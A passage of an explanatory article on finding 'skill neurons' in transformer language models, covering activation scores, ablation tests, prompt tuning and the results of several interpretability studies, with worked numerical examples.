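# Identifying skill neurons in large language models from natural text

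## Neurons, activations and skills

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. In the process, the model acquires abilities that nobody programmed into it, such as adding, judging whether a review is favourable, or making a verb agree with its subject. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained networks, and some try to trace these abilities to neurons, the network's smallest parts. A typical study records how active each neuron is on many texts and picks out the neurons whose activity correlates with a skill. More careful studies then switch those neurons off to see whether the model gets worse at the skill.

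### The feed-forward layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and updates the vectors in a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which moves information between token positions, and then a feed-forward layer (often called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Both parts add their result to the token's vector instead of overwriting it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the vector at any depth as the sum of the starting vector and every contribution from the parts below. Researchers can therefore examine the contributions one at a time.

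The neurons sit in the feed-forward layer. In the plain version of the layer, which Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, studied, each neuron has a vector of input weights k, a bias b and a vector of output weights v. For a token with vector x its activation is

a = f(k · x + b)

Here k · x means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products, and f is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron then contributes a × v to the token's vector. The layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus a constant.

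Current models mostly have a gated layer instead. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed it, and Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, describe one variant, SwiGLU, as the default in modern language models. A gated neuron has two vectors of input weights, g and u, and its activation is

a = (u · x) × SiLU(g · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU(z) is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is large and positive, so g · x gates u · x.

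For example, a token vector might have only two entries, x = (1, 2), and a neuron might have g = (0.5, 0.75) and u = (1, 0.5). The gate gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 2, and SiLU(2) is about 1.76. The product with u is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the activation is about 3.52. With output weights (0.1, −0.3), the neuron adds roughly (0.35, −1.06) to the token's vector. For a token with x = (2, −2), the gate gives −0.5, SiLU(−0.5) is about −0.19 and the product with u is 1. The activation is therefore about −0.19, and the neuron adds almost nothing. A plain ReLU neuron with input weights (0.5, 0.75) and no bias would have activations of 2 and 0 on the same two tokens.

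An activation thus belongs to one neuron at one token position in one input. A text of fifty tokens yields fifty activations per neuron, so researchers in every study must choose which position to use or how to combine the activations. Even models that are small by current standards have many neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 229,376 and 350,208 in models of two to four billion parameters.

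Other papers use the word "neuron" differently. For example, in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021), it means a single entry of a token's vector. Wang and colleagues use it only for feed-forward units because they want to know how skills are distributed over the model's parameters, which stay the same from input to input.

### Skills, and the texts that exercise them

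A skill is an ability that a model shows across many inputs. A model that can add, for example, gives correct answers to sums that never occurred in its training data. A fact is narrower. Completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris" takes one stored association, and the neurons behind it need not help with any other capital. A word detector is a neuron that activates strongly wherever a certain word occurs. A detector for "terrible" would correlate fairly well with negative reviews but would not help with "not terrible". Wang and colleagues found that their skill neurons typically do not activate selectively on task keywords.

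A topic is what a text is about, which can differ from the skill the text requires. A history of the abacus is about arithmetic but requires no adding, and a question about scaling a soup recipe from four people to twelve requires multiplication even though its topic is cooking. Topic and skill can also overlap. Wang and colleagues include topic classification among their tasks, and a handful of topic detectors might be all the skill that task requires.

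Researchers can study a skill on curated input, which is text they write or select so that the skill varies and little else does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) uses minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentence beginnings that differ in one respect. For example, "The parents" should be followed by "are", and "The parent" by "is". If a neuron's activation differs greatly between the two, the cause is either the plural or the particular noun, and a few hundred pairs with other nouns can show which.

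Natural input is text as it occurs. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) drew most of their prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. One of their examples is "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there". The next word should again be "are", so the prompt involves verb agreement. But it also contains numerals and reads like a probability puzzle, its subject comes after the verb, and it has no partner sentence that differs only in grammatical number. Natural text still has an advantage, because for many interesting behaviours researchers may have no hypothesis from which to construct pairs, as Arora and colleagues point out.

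### Three families of score

To rank hundreds of thousands of neurons, a researcher needs a score for each. The simplest score is the correlation between a neuron's activation and something else that varies from input to input, such as a label or the model's error. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Pearson coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1.

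For tasks with two labels, Wang and colleagues use a related measure, predictivity. They take the neuron's mean activation as a threshold, predict one label when the activation is above it and the other when it is below, and compute the share of correct predictions. If this rule is right on only 15% of inputs, the neuron still has a predictivity of 85%, because the reversed rule is right on the other 85%. Both groups measure activations at the positions of soft prompts, which are trained vectors that they place in the input.

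Another family of methods relies on a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from many activations at once. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and the size of a neuron's weight is the neuron's score. The result depends on the probe as well as on the neurons. Antverg and Belinkov tried several rankings and probes on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual model. In almost half of the cases, good rankings beat random ones and random ones beat reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, one probe could do better with a random or even a reversed ranking than another probe did with its own best ranking.

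Attribution starts from the model's output. For a given prompt, let ŷ be the token to which the model gives the highest probability. Shilov and colleagues score a neuron with activation a by

score = | a × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂a |

The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which the log-probability of ŷ changes as the activation changes. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates how much the log-probability would change if the activation went to zero. If the gradient is 0.2 for the activation of 3.52 in the example above, the score is about 0.70, so removing the neuron should cut the token's probability roughly in half. For a minimal pair, researchers use the difference between the two activations instead of a.

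This score needs no label, and researchers can compute it for a single prompt, which makes it convenient for natural text. But it is a linear estimate, and transformers are far from linear, so the error can be large when the activation is far from zero. Different versions of attribution can also select different neurons. Li and Subramani ranked neurons for the same tasks with two refined versions, and the resulting sets shared on average only 16% of their combined members.

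### Ablation

To test whether a neuron affects a model's output, researchers ablate it: they replace its activation while the model runs, leave the rest of the model alone, and see how the output changes. The replacement may be zero, the neuron's average activation, or its activation on another input. Zero is the easiest choice, but it is questionable because a neuron may never have that value in normal operation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that performance can then fall for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function, and uses the activation from another input instead. The problem is not always serious in practice, since Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their zero ablations with averages.

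Neurons are necessary for a skill if the skill breaks when researchers ablate them. Ablating any large set of neurons does some damage, so a fair test compares the chosen set with a random set of the same size. Li and Subramani take the accuracy after ablating the random set, subtract the accuracy after ablating the chosen set, and divide the difference by the intact model's accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90% of sums right when intact, 85% with 200 random neurons ablated, and 40% with 200 chosen neurons ablated. Necessity is then (85 − 40) / 90, or 0.5.

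In the opposite test, for sufficiency, researchers keep the chosen neurons, ablate all others in the layers under test, and check whether the skill survives. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports both tests for late-layer neurons that rank highly for arithmetic whether it is written in symbols, words or code. Keeping only these neurons recovered nearly all of the arithmetic performance. Removing them degraded it rapidly, whereas removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

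A sufficient set of neurons does not perform the addition alone, because attention and the untested layers remain active. The test is also uninformative if ablating every neuron in the tested layers leaves the prediction unchanged, since any set would then count as sufficient. Shilov and colleagues guard against this by checking that the prediction changes when they ablate nearly all of those layers' neurons.

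Neurons are specific to a skill if ablating them harms that skill and leaves others intact, so testing specificity requires at least two skills. *CRANE* (2026), a study of neurons for particular languages, compares the drop in performance on the target language with the largest drop on any other language. Neurons can be necessary without being specific, since a model may need some of them to produce any sensible text. Li and Subramani found this pattern among attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, where removing another task's components reduced a task's accuracy about as much as removing its own.

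A correlation establishes none of these properties. Suppose a neuron's activation is high on favourable reviews and low on unfavourable ones. Later layers may not use the signal, or a hundred other neurons may carry it too, and in either case the model can perform the skill without this neuron. The correlation also does not show that the neuron could support the skill if the neurons around it were removed. Nor does it establish specificity, because the researchers compared the activation with only one label. The neuron may correlate just as strongly with exclamation marks, or with another skill that nobody measured. Conversely, a neuron with a constant activation correlates with nothing, but the model may still fail without it.

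Experiments provide evidence for the gap. Antverg and Belinkov found that the units most informative to a probe overlap only partly with the units that change the model's predictions when modified. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small models and identified neurons selective for the agent of a sentence, the one who does something. Ablating these neurons hurt performance in the smaller models and improved it in the larger ones. Zhao and colleagues accordingly describe their findings as correlational and leave the causal question to later work.

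Ablating a single neuron can also mislead, by making a redundant neuron look irrelevant. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies a model whose feed-forward layer is built from logical operations, and reports that ablating one readable unit barely changed the predictions. But many units carried the same signal, and removing it from all of them at once did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size.

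### Why researchers doubted single neurons

Two results from 2017 made single units look promising. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, a design older than the transformer, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked the sentiment of the text. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value made the network generate reviews with matching sentiment, though the negative ones sometimes contained a friendly sentence. This shows that the unit influences the output, but not whether the network depends on it.

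In *Network Dissection*, published the same year, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) matched units of image networks with labelled concepts such as objects, textures and colours. They marked the image regions where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5% and measured the overlap with regions that people had labelled. They then randomly rotated one layer's representation, making each of its 256 units a mixture of the original units. The rotation loses no information, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so concepts lined up far better with single units than with arbitrary mixtures. Barez and colleagues give a structural reason to expect something similar in a transformer's feed-forward layer. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which singles out the neurons from all other directions in which one could measure the layer.

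Many neurons, however, do not fit a single description. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offered superposition as an explanation: a network may store more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, which works tolerably as long as few features are present at once. If so, the neuron is the wrong unit of analysis, and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separately trained network that approximates a vector of activations h as Dz, where z is a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one token, and each column of D is the direction of one feature.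 Many SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with enough neurons for every feature. The debate over neurons reopened in 2026, when Arora and colleagues found that neurons explain a model's behaviour on verb agreement as compactly as SAE features do. Researchers now also dispute whether polysemantic neurons serve several unrelated functions.

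## Skill neurons found with trained prompts on labelled tasks

The name "skill neuron" comes from the 2022 study by Wang and colleagues, who asked whether single neurons in a language model carry the answer to a classification task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. They used RoBERTa-base, a model trained on English text to fill in blanked-out words. It has 110 million parameters and 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 neurons in all. The model is very small by 2026 standards, and the study covers only one model, one language and one kind of task. But every input had a label and the researchers ran several controls, so readers can check their claims one at a time.

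### Prompt tuning

RoBERTa has to be adapted before it can classify reviews. Prompt tuning does this without changing the model's weights, whereas the usual method, further training of all the weights, would alter the neurons under study. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) proposed prompt tuning for T5, a family of Google models, in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They placed additional vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the vectors of the input text and trained only these. In an ordinary prompt, each word has a vector from the model's fixed vocabulary, whereas the vectors of a soft prompt can take any values that help with the task. Lester and colleagues could not interpret the trained prompts, apart from label words they had used as starting values.

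A soft prompt of five vectors for the largest T5 has only 20,480 trained parameters, while the model itself has 11 billion. With 100 vectors, prompt tuning performed as well as training all of that model's weights, but it did worse than full training on smaller models.

Wang and colleagues used 127 vectors of 768 entries each, so they trained 97,536 numbers per task. The model received a blank, the soft prompt and then the text. Training adjusted the prompt until the model filled the blank with "Positive" for favourable reviews and "Negative" for unfavourable ones. RoBERTa's attention runs in both directions, so information from the review also reaches the prompt positions, and a neuron's activation there varies from review to review. (In a model that reads strictly from left to right, a prompt at the front would receive nothing from the text behind it.)

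The researchers could thus measure a neuron's activation at the same 127 positions for every text, whatever its length. Earlier studies had used its average or maximum activation over the words of the text. Wang and colleagues tried both and found hardly any highly predictive neurons. They leave open why the prompt makes such a difference.

### Computing predictivity

Predictivity is the accuracy of a threshold at a neuron's mean activation, or of the reversed rule if that does better. The researchers compute this mean, the baseline, for each neuron N and prompt position p over all training texts. They then measure Acc(N, p), the accuracy of the unreversed rule (above the baseline means positive), on a separate validation set:

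Pred(N, p) = max(Acc(N, p), 1 − Acc(N, p))

As an example, take one neuron, two prompt positions and six invented sentences. Suppose the baseline is 0.20 at position 1 and 0.50 at position 2.

| Sentence | Label | Activation at position 1 | Prediction | Activation at position 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish. | positive | 0.31 | positive | 0.12 | negative |
| I would watch it again tomorrow. | positive | 0.25 | positive | 0.38 | negative |
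| The cast is superb. | positive | 0.14 | negative | 0.61 | positive |
| Two hours I will never get back. | negative | 0.09 | negative | 0.83 | positive |
| The plot makes no sense. | negative | 0.27 | positive | 0.74 | positive |
| Not terrible, but close. | negative | 0.11 | negative | 0.66 | positive |

At position 1, the rule is right on four of the six sentences, so Acc and the predictivity are both 0.67. At position 2, it is right on only one, "The cast is superb," so Acc is 0.17 and the predictivity is 0.83.

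The neuron keeps the score of its best position, here 0.83. The researchers repeat the procedure with five soft prompts that they trained from different random starting values, and average the results:

Pred(N) = (1/5) × the sum, over the five prompts, of the highest Pred(N, p) in each

If the other four prompts gave 0.83, 1.00, 0.67 and 0.83, the neuron's final predictivity would again be 0.83. The skill neurons are those with the highest predictivity, with no fixed cut-off.

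Six sentences would be far too few in practice. With 36,864 neurons and 127 positions, there are about 4.7 million combinations, and if they all responded at random, about 146,000 would have perfect predictivity on six sentences. The validation set for SST-2, one of the sentiment tasks, has 13,470 sentences, so chance would raise the highest predictivity by only about two percentage points.

A threshold separates two labels, so tasks with three need a further step. For tweets that may be positive, negative or neutral, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons once for positive against negative and once for neutral against the rest, using the soft prompt of the full task both times. A list of 100 skill neurons takes 50 from each ranking. To get a three-way answer, they trained a small classifier on the activations of the best neuron from each ranking. They did the same for MNLI, a task about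 whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only two of the four topics in AG News and two of the fourteen in DBpedia. For skills without a fixed set of labels, Zhao and colleagues later correlated activations with auxiliary metrics.

### Accuracy on seven tasks

The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Best neuron" means a single neuron, except for TweetEval and MNLI, where it means the two neurons and the small classifier. The last three columns show the controls on pre-training.

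| Task | What the model decides | Tuned model | Best neuron | Best neuron, random prompt | Best neuron, random model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | is a sentence from a film review favourable? | 91.8 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 52.8 | 50 |
| IMDB | is a film review favourable? | 91.6 | 92.0 | 76.7 | 58.0 | 50 |
| TweetEval | is a tweet positive, negative or neutral? | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 33.3 |
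| MNLI | does a sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 76.8 | 74.7 | 39.8 | 32.2 | 33.3 |
| QNLI | does a sentence contain the answer to a question? | 85.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 54.3 | 50 |
| AG News | is an article about business or sports? | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 62.7 | 50 |
| DBpedia | is an article about a company or an athlete? | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 60.9 | 50 |

On the five tasks with two labels, applying a threshold to one neuron's activation classifies about as accurately as the whole tuned model. Radford and colleagues had found a similar unit for sentiment in a recurrent network. The neuron's accuracy does not show that it helps to produce the model's answer, because a neuron that only carries the finished answer would match the model just as closely.

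The exception is TweetEval, where the two neurons score 56.0% and the tuned model scores 70.0%. A classifier that always answers "neutral" would already score 48.3%, because that share of the test tweets is neutral. The two neurons beat that baseline by less than 8 points and the tuned model by nearly 22.

To check that their neurons are not word detectors, Wang and colleagues listed the words whose vectors are most and least similar to the top SST-2 neuron's weights, and the words with the highest and lowest average activation. They concluded that none of these words convey sentiment, but the least similar words include "sham", "bogus" and "uneven", and those with the lowest activations include "repression", "illegal" and "abusers". The neuron may well respond a little to negative vocabulary, though this would hardly explain 91.6% accuracy.

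Another concern is that the neurons help the model produce the words "Positive" and "Negative" and have little to do with judging reviews. To test this, the researchers replaced the label words with random words from the vocabulary, trained new prompts and ranked the neurons again. The rankings for different label words had an average Spearman correlation of 0.87, where 1 means identical orderings, so the neurons are not tied to particular output words. But a neuron that represents the finished answer would also pass this test, because a review is favourable or unfavourable whichever label words the model has to write.

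### The noise test

To test whether the model depends on its skill neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the neurons' activations. They disturbed neurons in order from most to least predictive, then compared the results with disturbing them in random order. On every task, accuracy fell much faster when they started with the skill neurons.

The same test gives some evidence that skill neurons are task-specific. Accuracy on TweetEval dropped much more when the researchers disturbed neurons in the order of their ranking for the other two sentiment tasks than when they used the rankings for the inference or topic tasks. The rankings are also clearly more correlated between tasks of the same type, and neurons become more task-specific towards the upper layers. Other researchers have since measured the overlap between tasks in much larger models.

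Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that selective neurons are no more important to a network than unselective ones. Wang and colleagues got the same result when they ranked RoBERTa's neurons by that study's selectivity index, since disturbing the top neurons did no more harm than disturbing random ones. Only the ranking by predictivity found neurons that mattered more than random ones.

The noise test thus supports only a limited claim that skill neurons are necessary for the task. One limit is that the same noise affects some neurons more than others. If a neuron's activations differ by only 0.1 between favourable and unfavourable reviews, noise of this size hides the difference, whereas a difference of 5 survives almost intact. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, set activations to zero instead, because they wanted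 to compare RoBERTa with T5, whose activations are much larger.

A loss of accuracy also does not show whether the model mistook good reviews for bad ones or stopped giving sensible answers. Antverg and Belinkov set a stricter standard, under which an intervention on tense should turn "makes" into "made", not into "prepared" or a comma. In a multilingual model, they could zero about 400 of the 768 entries of a token's vector in an early layer without affecting the output. When errors appeared, they were mostly common words or punctuation. Shifting entries towards the average for another label worked much better. With 50 entries chosen for Spanish gender, the shift made 49% of predictions wrong, and in 37% of all predictions the model produced the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 entries made only 1% of predictions wrong, and none of those errors were the intended kind.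 These entries are not feed-forward neurons, but the same standard would apply to a sentiment neuron, where an intervention should turn "Positive" into "Negative" without changing anything else the model does.

The test also does not show that these particular neurons are special. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, examined a similar, later claim about neurons that predict whether a model's answer is made up. In a model with 348,160 neurons, a probe designed to select few neurons picked out between 4 and 10 on each of three question sets. Suppressing these neurons changed accuracy significantly, though by only 2.4 points on one set of trivia questions. But 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside the selection, and resampling the training data often led to different neurons being selected. A neuron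 can therefore be predictive and have a causal effect, yet still be one of many that would have served equally well. Cavus and colleagues recommend checking for such correlated neurons, repeating the selection on resampled data, and drawing the random comparison neurons from the same layers.

### Pruning

Wang and colleagues also used skill neurons to shrink the model, which comes close to testing whether those neurons are sufficient for a task. In the upper nine layers, they kept the top 2% of neurons for a task active and fixed the other 98% at their baseline activations. A neuron with a constant activation always adds the same vector, so they could delete it and add that vector to the layer's constant term. The pruned model had 66.6% of the original parameters and ran about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast.

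With prompt tuning, the pruned models reached 89.3% accuracy on SST-2, against 91.8% for the full model, and 69.0% on TweetEval, against 70.0%. Accuracy fell more on tasks that require relating two sentences, from 76.8% to 70.0% on MNLI and from 85.7% to 81.0% on QNLI. So a few hundred neurons in the upper layers are enough for most of the performance. It is less clear that these have to be skill neurons, because the lowest three layers and all the attention remained intact, and the soft prompt could adapt to the pruning. The study doesn't report the natural comparison, a model with a random 2% of its neurons left active.

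### Whether the skills come from pre-training

According to Wang and colleagues, the neurons most likely acquire their skills in pre-training, the original training on unlabelled text, and prompt tuning only makes these skills visible. The neurons' weights do come from pre-training, because prompt tuning leaves them unchanged. But the prompt contains almost 100,000 numbers fitted to the labels, and it could make neurons separate texts that they would not otherwise separate. The researchers therefore also looked for skill neurons using random vectors as the prompt, and using untuned prompts in ordinary words.

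How much of the neurons' ability exists before prompt tuning depends on the task. With a random prompt, the best neuron still separates business from sports articles with 96.0% accuracy, so tuning contributes almost nothing to this distinction. On SST-2, accuracy is 78.1% with a random prompt, 83.3% with a prompt in words and 91.6% after tuning, so most of the ability was already there. On MNLI, the neurons reach only 39.8% with a random prompt and 40.5% with a prompt in words, a few points above chance, but 74.7% after tuning. The weights may contain what is needed to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but no neuron does this much better than chance without a trained prompt.

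A further control replaces the pre-trained model with one whose weights are random. Its best neuron still reaches 62.7% on AG News, where chance is 50%. Picking the best of many neurons cannot explain the difference, because on the 12,034 validation articles the best of 4.7 million random guessers would score below 53%. The likely reason is that sports and business articles contain different words. Random layers turn different words into different activations, and among thousands of neurons some happen to respond more to one vocabulary than to the other. *No Training Required* (2019) is a partial parallel. Its random encoders produced surprisingly good sentence representations for classification, although their word vectors came from a trained model.

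For AG News, 62.7% is therefore a fairer baseline than 50%. The trained neurons still score far above it, which supports the case for pre-training. The TweetEval results don't support it, because the random model scores 48.3% and the pre-trained model with a random prompt scores 48.2%. The random model's score was the same in all five runs and equals the share of neutral tweets, so its classifier probably answered "neutral" every time.

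Most interpretability studies would look less convincing without a random model as a control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on both trained and random models. In many settings, the resulting features scored similarly on the usual measures of how well they can be explained. They call for random models as a routine baseline.

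Wang and colleagues also adapted RoBERTa in two other ways, by inserting small trainable layers (adapters) and by training only the bias terms (BitFit). Neither method changes the neurons' input and output weights. The resulting models lost much of their accuracy when the researchers disturbed the neurons they had found with soft prompts. The neurons therefore matter under all three kinds of adaptation, which would be unlikely if the soft prompt had created their role.

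### T5 and adversarial text

Ackermann and Ohmer repeated the experiment with RoBERTa and with the encoder of T5-base, the half of the model that reads the input. They used eight two-label datasets covering sentiment, paraphrases, question answering and ethical judgement. Both models had a few highly predictive neurons, mostly in the upper layers, and the neuron rankings were again similar for tasks of the same type. Zeroing the most predictive 1% to 15% of neurons did much more damage than zeroing the same number at random. In T5, zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, probably because many were already inactive.

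Ackermann and Ohmer then tested the soft prompts on adversarial examples, texts with small changes such as typos or synonyms that keep the meaning but mislead models. The prompts performed poorly. When the task was to judge whether two questions were paraphrases, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 37.2%, and T5's from 88.7% to 59.2%. They also computed every neuron's predictivity on the adversarial texts and compared the rankings with the original ones. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.84 for T5 but between −0.01 and 0.07 for RoBERTa, so in RoBERTa different neurons predicted the label on adversarial text than on ordinary text. Zeroing the original skill neurons hurt T5's performance on adversarial text more than zeroing random ones, but RoBERTa showed no such difference.

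Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that a model is more robust if the same skill neurons remain active when the text changes. They compared only two models, so this is still a hypothesis. The comparison is also uneven because the adversarial texts were designed to fool relatives of RoBERTa. T5's many inactive neurons raise its correlations too, though the difference between the models remained after the researchers corrected for this.

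On the adversarial texts, almost all neurons had a predictivity higher than the model's accuracy. For RoBERTa, this follows partly from the definition of predictivity, which cannot fall below 50%, while the model's accuracy did. But the neurons' accuracies without the reversed rule were also higher than the model's. Some neurons apparently encode information about the right answer that the model does not use. Antverg and Belinkov had described this gap between encoded and used information.

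### Gradients in place of activations

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, looked for skills in the neurons' gradients. They tested seven models, the largest of which was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. For each neuron in a sample, they shifted the activation in small steps and recorded the probability of the correct answer. For shifts of up to 2 in either direction, the probability followed a nearly straight line for more than 90% of the neurons in six models and for 65% in the seventh. The slope of this line is the neuron empirical gradient.

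Measuring one slope takes about a hundred runs of the model, so the researchers estimate it from the ordinary gradient, which they can compute for all neurons at once:

estimated slope = sign(a) × ∂p / ∂a

Here a is the activation and p is the probability of the answer. The factor sign(a) makes the estimate positive if the probability rises as the activation moves away from zero. Across the seven models, the correlation between the estimates and the measured slopes ranged from 0.59 to 1.00.

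Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga put multiple-choice questions to the models in ordinary words, without a soft prompt. For each neuron, they computed the slope for every possible answer. They kept the neurons whose slope was most consistently the highest, or most consistently the lowest, for the correct answer, and used their votes to answer new questions. On AG News, this time with all four topics, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters answered 58.8% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for the vote by slopes and 84.9% for a method based on activations. On commonsense questions, slopes reached 63.9% and activations 61.3%. In most of the models tested, slopes were slightly better on questions of fact and common sense, and activations were better on topics and on detecting made-up statements.

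These neurons still worked well when the researchers changed the instructions or the worked examples in the prompt, but not when they changed the answer words, for instance from "yes" and "no" to "a" and "b". This result is compatible with the 0.87 correlation in RoBERTa, despite the apparent conflict, because the two methods measure different things. A slope is always calculated for one particular answer word, while an activation at a soft prompt isn't tied to one. Wang and colleagues also trained a new prompt for each pair of label words.

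The study also weakens the idea that a skill belongs to a few special neurons. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga divided the 352,256 neurons of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 into groups of 64 in order of rank. Accuracy declined only gradually from group to group, and even the lowest group did better than chance. The use of gradients may explain part of this. A neuron's gradient is the product of its output weights and the gradient at the token's vector, and the gradient at that vector is the same for all neurons in a layer at that position. Every neuron's gradient therefore contains some information about how the whole model responds to the question, whatever the neuron itself contributes.

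A more flexible classifier, a random forest that combines the slopes of many neurons, reached 100% on several tasks. One of these tasks asks in which of four years a statement was true. The model answered only 24.3% of these questions correctly, slightly below chance. The forest probably picked up a regularity in how the questions or their options were put together, rather than perfect knowledge of dates that the model cannot use. The study has no random-model control that could distinguish these explanations.

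## Neurons correlated with outside labels and with the model's own loss

Predictivity works only when the model has to output one of two classes. In a November 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues replaced the class label with an auxiliary metric, which can be any number researchers can compute for each input. It may be an outside label, such as whether a question calls for spatial reasoning, or a fact about the model, such as its loss on the correct answer. This lets researchers study tasks in which the model writes whole sentences. With the loss as the metric, they may also find skills they had not thought of. Three of the paper's five authors had also worked on the 2022 study by Wang and colleagues, and the method keeps that study's soft prompts.

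### The four stages

The researchers first train a soft prompt for a task while keeping the model's weights fixed. They then compute the auxiliary metric for every example in a validation set, correlate it with each neuron's activation at each position of the soft prompt, and keep the neurons with the strongest correlations. Finally, they read the validation examples on which a selected neuron is most or least active and try to work out what these have in common.

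The model was the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 1.5 with 1.8 billion parameters, and the soft prompt had 20 vectors. Since Qwen reads strictly from left to right, Zhao and colleagues placed the soft prompt after the instruction and before the answer. Training adjusts the prompt to minimise the average loss per token of the desired answer y:

loss = −(1/|y|) × the sum, over the tokens of y, of log p(token | instruction, soft prompt, earlier tokens of y)

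Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Because of this order, the soft prompt receives information from the whole instruction and none from the answer, so a neuron's activation there reflects what the model has computed about the question before generating the answer.

With the soft prompt, as in the 2022 study, the researchers don't have to combine activations over texts of different lengths. Averaging can hide a strong response to a single word, and taking the maximum can pick up a stray peak. It is also unclear at which token a skill like relating two objects in space should show up. The soft prompt gives the researchers the same 20 positions to choose from for every text.

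For one neuron at one position, let a be the activation on an example and m the metric, with means ā and m̄ over the N validation examples. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ (a − ā)(m − m̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (m − m̄)² )

where each sum runs over the N examples. The six invented review sentences from the previous section can serve as an illustration, with a metric of 1 for positive and 0 for negative. At position 2, the positive sentences had activations of 0.12, 0.38 and 0.61, and the negative ones 0.83, 0.74 and 0.66. The numerator is −0.56 and the denominator √(0.344 × 1.5), or about 0.72, so r is −0.78. At position 1, the same calculation gives 0.45.

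Zhao and colleagues then score each neuron by its highest correlation across all positions, and only afterwards rank the neurons by absolute value. The neuron in the example therefore scores 0.45, and its stronger correlation of −0.78 is ignored. A neuron can have a negative score only if its correlation is negative at all 20 positions, and the score is then the weakest of the 20. Predictivity avoids this problem because it considers the reversed rule at each position before choosing the best one. If the researchers' code follows their formula, they may have missed neurons whose activation falls when the metric rises, but this casts no doubt on the neurons they found. Taking absolute values before choosing the highest correlation would fix the problem.

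The paper describes the method as a strict generalisation of the earlier one, because setting the metric to 0 for one class and 1 for the other selects neurons that predict the class. The two scores can still rank neurons differently. Predictivity counts how many examples fall on the correct side of a threshold, while Pearson's r also depends on how far apart the activations are, so a few extreme values can dominate it.

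### Spatial reasoning and metaphor

The first experiment adapts *Skill-Mix*, a test of whether models can combine skills. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) picked random sets of k skills from a list of N and, for each set, asked a model to write a text using all k skills. The number of possible sets grows roughly as N to the power k, so even for modest k the model most likely has to write something unlike any text in its training data.

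Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 write pairs of questions and answers, each targeting only one skill, either spatial reasoning or the creation of metaphors. The metric indicated whether the skill was spatial reasoning. The ten best neurons all had correlations with this metric of at least 0.83 in absolute value, which means that a linear relationship explains at least about 69% of the variance (0.83 squared). The best neuron's activations formed clearly different distributions for the two skills.

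In the experiments with RoBERTa, the label was also the word the model had to produce, so a skill neuron could simply encode the answer. Qwen had to write a sentence and never had to name the skill, so its neurons contain information about the type of question even though training the soft prompt did not directly require it.

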